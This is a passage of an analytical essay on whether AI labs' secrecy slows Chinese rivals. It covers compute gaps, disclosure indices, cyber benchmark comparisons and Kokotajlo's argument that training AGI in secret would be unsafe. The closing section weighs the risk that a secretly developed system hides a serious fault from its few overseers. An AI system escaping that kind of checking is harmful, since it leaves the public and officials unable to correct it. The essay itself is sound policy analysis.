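Besides secrecy, the most obvious explanation for the lag is compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese chip makers are behind. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, but Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as suggesting that the gap may be widening, which he has less reason than most to say.

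The Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because a method helps a poorer company catch up only if it helps that company more than its richer rivals. If everyone's training becomes twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold. The essay adds that a company that learned a method on the day a model came out would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders moved on.

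This is a good argument that copying won't put Chinese companies in front, but a weaker one that secrecy makes no difference. Published methods leave the gap unchanged if both sides can read them. But American companies can read DeepSeek's methods, while DeepSeek can't easily read theirs. This should lengthen the lag somewhat.

One would expect secrecy to hurt rivals most by hiding the results of experiments. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to research and development, and only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went partly to finding out what works. Suppose a company uses 80% of its research compute on experiments and 20% on its final run, and that reading a competitor's results would make half the experiments unnecessary. It could then move 40% of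 its compute to the final run, making that run three times as large, which would be a big gain for a company short of chips.

The actual gain is probably smaller, because a lab has to test whether a method that worked in another lab's model also works in its own, with different data and chips. This may be why MiniMax and Zhipu still experiment so much despite having DeepSeek's papers. Chinese labs are also held back by a shortage of expert-written training data in China.

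### What late methods cost in compute

The eight-month halving time that RAND's researchers cite comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted it to language models from 2012 to 2023. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, a rival that gets every new method m months late needs this many times as much compute for the same result:

2^(m/8)

The 3.4-month delay in the invented example of four routes means a rival needs about a third more compute, and a year's delay means it needs 2.8 times as much. But Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time runs from about five to fourteen months, so the multiple for a year's delay could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei's more recent estimate, that costs fall fourfold a year, implies a halving every six months, so a rival a year behind would need four times the compute.

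The formula assumes that the rival finds nothing by itself, that every method arrives equally late, and that a method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. The last assumption is doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the gains Ho and colleagues had estimated, a factor of about 22,000 over eleven years. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a factor of ten. Most of the gain they could eventually explain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

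If that also holds for newer methods, secrecy holds back a state with few chips less than the formula implies. For example, if a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of four for the company with the largest cluster, and that factor halves with every tenfold drop in compute, a rival with a tenth of the compute would save only a factor of two. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of many other innovations depend little on scale, so this probably applies to a few large advances and not to the everyday improvements that make up most of a laboratory's secrets.

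A delay in learning methods also doesn't translate month for month into a lag in capability. The leaders improve partly because they use more compute, and a rival with equal resources can do that without knowing anyone's secrets. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, which is close to its historical rate, while better methods make each unit of it go 2.8 times as far. Effective compute then grows about elevenfold a year. A rival with as much compute as the leaders, but with methods m months late, would be behind by:

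m × ln 2.8 / ln 11 ≈ 0.43m

A 3.4-month delay would put it about a month and a half behind, and a one-year delay about five months behind.

By the same arithmetic, a rival with a tenth of the compute should be about eleven months behind for that reason alone. Almost every lag that testers have measured is shorter. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the capabilities index less than six months after GPT-5's release.

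The chip shortage alone would predict a longer lag than the one observed. Distillation, clever engineering, or published research might be helping rivals catch up, or estimates of American compute might be too high. Either way, we can't find the effect of secrecy by subtracting the effect of chips from the lag, because the result is negative.

### Did the lag widen after 2023?

If secrecy slowed Chinese companies, their lag should have grown after March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and stopped publishing its methods.

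Chinese companies' lag behind American ones doesn't seem to have grown. It averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and the estimates of overall ability for 2026 are mostly between four and eight. The steady lag suggests that withheld methods get out, or become obsolete, about as fast as new ones appear. If American companies were building up a stock of methods that China couldn't find, Chinese companies would fall further behind every year.

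Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, however, so it provides no proper baseline from before labs became more secretive. Earlier evidence is sparse and hard to compare. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in May 2020, and Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model of about the same size, eleven months later. The gap was long even though the method was public, but few Chinese companies were then trying hard to build such models.

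Too much else also changed at about the same time. The American chip restrictions began five months before GPT-4 and should have lengthened the lag. ChatGPT's success should have shortened it by drawing money and talent into Chinese AI. ChatGPT also gave Chinese companies a strong model to distil, and Meta began to release weights that anyone could study. The lag has ranged from four to fourteen months, so an effect of one or two months would be invisible among these other changes. The steady lag is evidence against a very large effect of secrecy, but it is little evidence for or against a modest one.

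### How soon did rivals match Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview looks like a better experiment. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations to secure their software. For two months, rivals could not buy access to a model of its class through ordinary channels.

Claims that China had caught up began in June. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding certain software flaws. The tests behind such claims were narrow. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes one in which the models looked for a single type of flaw, where a website lets users open records that aren't theirs. Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at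 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

Kimi K3 did somewhat better in July, but a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI still placed it significantly below the leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not manage to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in about twenty.

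In August Zhipu reported much higher figures for GLM-5.3. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and 84.5% on CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. If Zhipu ran ExploitBench much as CAISI did, GLM-5.3 came within three points of Mythos Preview a little over four months after the announcement. Zhipu also said the new model had more than doubled its predecessor's score, which fits with the 21% CAISI had measured. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from later training and took about two months.

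These are a developer's own results on two tests. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. Matching Mythos Preview overall should take longer. In July, the blogger scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and predicted that they would match it in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement, with a plausible range of about nine to fourteen months. The trends for Moonshot and Zhipu alone pointed to late December 2026. These forecasts are based on a short data series, and scaling01 also had to estimate Mythos Preview's score.

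A gap of four months on one skill and perhaps nine to eleven overall would be longer than most of the lags testers measured in 2026, but that would not show that secrecy about training caused the gap. Anthropic keeps the training details of all its best models secret. Mythos Preview differed from the others because hardly anyone could use it, so a long lag would mainly show the value of withholding outputs. Mythos Preview is also reputedly an enormous model, and a company without enough chips could not train one like it even with full instructions.

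Rivals were not fully isolated throughout this period either. Anthropic had announced what the model could do, so rivals knew that the goal was within reach. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Later that month the US Commerce Department required licences before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody. Chinese companies therefore went from almost no access to some access and back to none within a few weeks.

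### How much of the lag secrecy could explain

Neither test isolates the effect of withheld methods, so the best remaining guide is o1 and R1, the one important case with clear dates. R1 came out 130 days after o1, so publishing o1's recipe could have saved DeepSeek at most 130 days. If every withheld method reached China 130 days late, the formula above would give a lag of about 1.8 months, between a quarter and a half of an overall lag of four to eight months. The true delay for o1's method was probably only weeks, which would bring the 1.8 months down to well under one.

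But rivals may take a year to find methods that are less visible than o1's or that show up only in very large experiments. If most of the important secrets are of that kind, secrecy could account for about five months, which is most, and in some cases all, of the measured lag.

Secrecy may therefore account for anywhere from almost none of the lag to about five months of it, though the evidence better supports zero to two months. Narrowing the range would require a list of the methods American companies have withheld and the dates when each Chinese company found or obtained them. No single company has both the methods and the dates, and an intelligence service that had them would be unlikely to publish them.

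## What outside observers lose, and what they can still find out

Nobody outside the American companies can work out how much of China's lag comes from withheld methods, partly because the companies also withhold the compute figures needed for the calculation. Outside observers lose much other information too, but they learn some facts about training within months and others after years, and they can estimate a few themselves.

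### How much developers disclose

The most complete measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they built their best-known model, what the model can do and how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies scored an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023.

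The drop probably overstates the change. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, making several stricter and leaving only nine unchanged. The share of companies they approached that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

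Thirty-four of the indicators concern how the company made the model. Companies satisfied nine of these on average, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied three or fewer. The table shows the share of points some companies earned on four topics.

| Company | Where the data came from | What the data contains | Compute | The model's size and design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
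| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DeepSeek disclosed more about its compute than any of the large American laboratories. IBM's perfect marks show that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, although IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and has less to lose. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores, neither of which involves China: copyright lawsuits make companies wary of describing their data, and companies believe that compute is a competitive advantage.

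Companies that publish their weights are often secretive about training too. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 such releases against 24 of the index's indicators. Only two releases fully met the indicator on compute for the final training run. DeepSeek's score stayed at 6 out of 24 for three releases and then fell to 5, 4 and 3. The standard is strict, and a report can fail it but give enough numbers for an outsider to estimate the compute. Still, if DeepSeek keeps publishing less, the public will lose one of its best sources.

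A model's score of 90% on a test means much less if the questions were in its training data. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and Islam and Zaman found no adequate disclosure of this in any of the 41 releases they checked.

### The state's four routes, seen from a university or a newsroom

Law and professional ethics bar universities, newspapers and legislatures from stealing information. An American newspaper can generally publish what someone else took unlawfully, provided it had no part in the taking, so journalists have to wait for a leak. They waited more than a year to learn that a hacker had read OpenAI's internal discussions. Of the three, only a legislature can subpoena documents or require companies by law to disclose them, but it has to know roughly what to ask for.

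Researchers who leave a frontier company sometimes go to universities, and they know as much as those who go to ByteDance. A Chinese company can use a method without telling anyone, but a university can inform the public only by publishing. The former employer can then sue the paper's named authors for breaking their confidentiality agreements.

Some agreements have barred criticism as well as the disclosure of technical secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat to departing employees' shares after *Vox* reported on it that May.

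Distillation can give a university a capable small model, but it does little to help a reporter find out whose books a company trained on. Models do memorise some of their training text, and Islam and Zaman note that earlier researchers had recovered training examples, some containing personal information, from models' outputs. A newspaper can therefore sometimes show that a model learned from its articles, but not what share of the training data they made up or that some other source wasn't used.

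Rediscovery takes money. Suppose a university has 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a large cluster by academic standards, each rated at about 10^15 FLOP a second and running at 40% of that speed. It would need this long for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's:

3.3 × 10^24 / (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 95 days

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same cluster nearly eight years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. Even a university that could afford the run would learn only one way to train such a model, and still wouldn't know how OpenAI trained its own.

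Outside observers are often trying to establish a fact about one particular company, and such facts hardly matter to a state that mostly wants the capability.

### What outsiders have found out anyway

Data centres are hard to hide, even when their owners are secretive. Researchers at Epoch AI study satellite images and building permits, and can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

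Companies also reveal a lot to investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines power figures disclosed by developers with financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own work on data centres. It estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from about 1 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips among its own laboratory, its cloud customers and other uses. These figures cover all of a laboratory's computing, including answering customers, so they give only a rough upper limit on the computing available for any one training run.

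Lawsuits have uncovered facts that no company would have volunteered. In June 2025, in a case authors had brought against Anthropic, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Most of the downloads dated from 2021 and 2022, so the public waited three or four years to learn their full extent. Secrecy mainly kept this information from the authors, since it was almost no use to Chinese companies, which could find the same pirate libraries themselves.

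Chinese developers' technical papers describe how a strong model can be made, and fully open projects such as Olmo 3 also release their data and code. A scientist who wants to know how filtering the data changes a model's behaviour can study those projects, but they are a poor guide to what is in Claude or GPT-6.

The newest source of information is the companies themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss over time, going back to GPT-3.5. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic did the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. The loss measures a model's prediction errors before any reinforcement learning. It is often given as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which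 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

These figures let outsiders compare a company's progress from year to year without trusting its choice of benchmarks. They contain no information about data or, as Kaplan notes, about the reinforcement learning that follows. Outsiders also can't convert them into compute without knowing how efficiently each company trains.

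### One fact in detail: training compute

Outsiders have worked harder to estimate total training compute than any other withheld detail. Epoch AI lists models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. A version that runs to mid-2025 has 33 entries, and Epoch AI marks only one figure, for Inflection-2, as directly reported by the developer. For seven other models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, Epoch AI multiplied the model's size by the amount of data, as anyone can for DeepSeek-V3. Eight entries, including o1 and o3, have no figure, only a judgement that the model was probably above the threshold.

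When a developer gives almost no details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses that curve to estimate the new model's compute. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, presumably because V2 was unusually efficient.

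Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out how wrong its figures might be. With good information, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate nine times out of ten. With doubtful assumptions the factor is 10, and for speculative estimates it is 31. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of the last kind, because the estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that OpenAI had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their rated speed:

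25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's own estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the leak was accurate, the public had a good estimate four months after the model's release, but otherwise that estimate could be badly off.

Outsiders today can make a similar estimate of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has said that it used more than 100,000 chips. Depending on the type of chip and the precision of the arithmetic, each could be rated at between 1 × 10^15 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP a second. If exactly 100,000 chips ran at 30% to 50% of their rated speed for 60 to 120 days, training took between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. An estimate in the middle of that range could be off by a factor of about four in either direction.

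A rival state starts with the same information as the public, but may also have sharper satellite images, intercepted messages or a source on the staff. An employee can give away a compute figure in one sentence. There is no public evidence that China has the figure for Astra. China's estimate could be exact, or off by up to the same factor of four as public estimates.

Publishing the number would help a Chinese engineer very little, since no one could learn from it how to build anything. Planners in Beijing would find it somewhat useful. They would learn from a high figure that they need more chips, and from a low one that OpenAI's methods are unusually good and perhaps worth stealing.

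The public would gain more. European law places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. Epoch AI found 22 further models that it believed were below the European threshold but couldn't confidently rule out, so a journalist can't easily check whether a company is obeying the law. Published figures would also help show how much of the American lead comes from chips and how much from better methods. Stanford HAI says its comparison of American and Chinese training compute can't be fully substantiated for recent years, because American developers haven't directly reported how much they used.

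This result doesn't apply to every training detail. A precise recipe for filtering data would help a rival laboratory a good deal, but most citizens couldn't use it.

### Weaker states, criminals and small firms

Others besides rival states and the public, such as criminal groups and small states, might want AI capabilities, and the report's question overlooks them. They have roughly the same access to training methods as a professor, so leaving a method out of a paper may be a real barrier to them.

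The barrier lasts only until somebody else publishes. When DeepSeek published R1's method, weak actors got it on the same day as everyone else. As long as Chinese companies release strong models and describe how they made them, American secrecy can delay weak actors only slightly longer than it delays China. The barrier would last longer if DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies became more secretive, as their recent reports suggest they might.

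Whether weak actors can afford to use a method also matters. Few criminals could use a pretraining recipe, but a cheap way to strengthen a public model or remove its safeguards would be dangerous in their hands. The case for withholding such a method is quite strong even if China already has it.

By contrast, a small start-up in Paris or Bangalore loses time and money when it has to repeat OpenAI's failed experiments, and repeating them makes no one safer.

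The developers' own governments and outside evaluators may see more than the public. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand documents that include a model's training compute, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. The public then depends on what these officials and evaluators are free to publish.

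### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has made the best-known argument that secrecy harms the public without stopping China. His argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that a company that built AGI would hide it for months while using it to build a stronger system.

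Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably miss a serious fault, because they would be rushed and would want to believe their methods had worked. If the system did obey them, they would hold more power than any group in history, and nobody outside could object in time.

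He used to expect that openness would set off a race that the least careful developer would win. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He compares secrecy about AI to that of the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The comparison is mostly fair. Officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, but most members approved the money without knowing its purpose, while Stalin had reports from inside Los Alamos. But this is only one case, and the public record of theft from AI companies is too thin to show that it would happen again. Kokotajlo's argument requires less than that of the critics of training secrecy, because China only has to learn that a powerful system exists and roughly what it can do. Dozens of people would know that, and any of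 them could pass it on without understanding how the system works.

One reply is that a leak helps one rival, whereas publication helps all of them at once. A spy's report goes to one government, which may doubt it and may share it with only a few of its companies. A published paper is available to every laboratory in the world on the same day, and readers have more reason to trust it because it carries the developer's name.

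How much secrecy matters depends on whether the danger comes from the first rival to learn something or from the number who know it. Suppose six foreign laboratories would each learn a certain fact on their own, with independent, exponentially distributed delays averaging nine months. On average, the first would learn it after 9/6, or 1.5, months and the last after about 22. Publishing the fact immediately would give up 1.5 months of lead over the fastest laboratory and nine months over the average one. Someone worried about China overtaking America should care mostly about the 1.5 months, while someone worried about how many groups could build a dangerous system should care about the nine.

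The reply is strongest against publishing methods or weights, and Kokotajlo doesn't propose either. He wants companies to publish their best internal test scores once their models pass some threshold, along with their argument that those models are safe, and to let at least ten thousand outside researchers use the models under heavy monitoring. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks people exaggerate this drawback.

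Two of these proposals could help rivals more than he acknowledges. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave rivals a useful hint without revealing the method, and publishing internal scores would give similar hints earlier. Giving ten thousand researchers access to unreleased models would expose the models to distillation, which keeping them in-house now prevents. Anthropic says it has caught Chinese companies using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, so some of the researchers might not be who they claimed to be. Publishing the safety argument is the easiest of the three proposals to defend, since most of it wouldn't help anyone train a model.

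AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) takes a middle position. It shares the worry that the public and policymakers can't see the dangers of unreleased models, but it also calls those models America's greatest technological advantage. It proposes that companies tell the government more about the models and guard them better against theft. This would satisfy someone who mainly fears a careless company, but not Kokotajlo, who expects the White House to be in on the secret.

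OpenAI has recently accepted a small version of his trade. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He nevertheless judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Anthropic followed within days. Both companies have strong commercial reasons to overstate the harm from disclosure, so their willingness to publish suggests that the harm is tolerable, at least for measures of progress.
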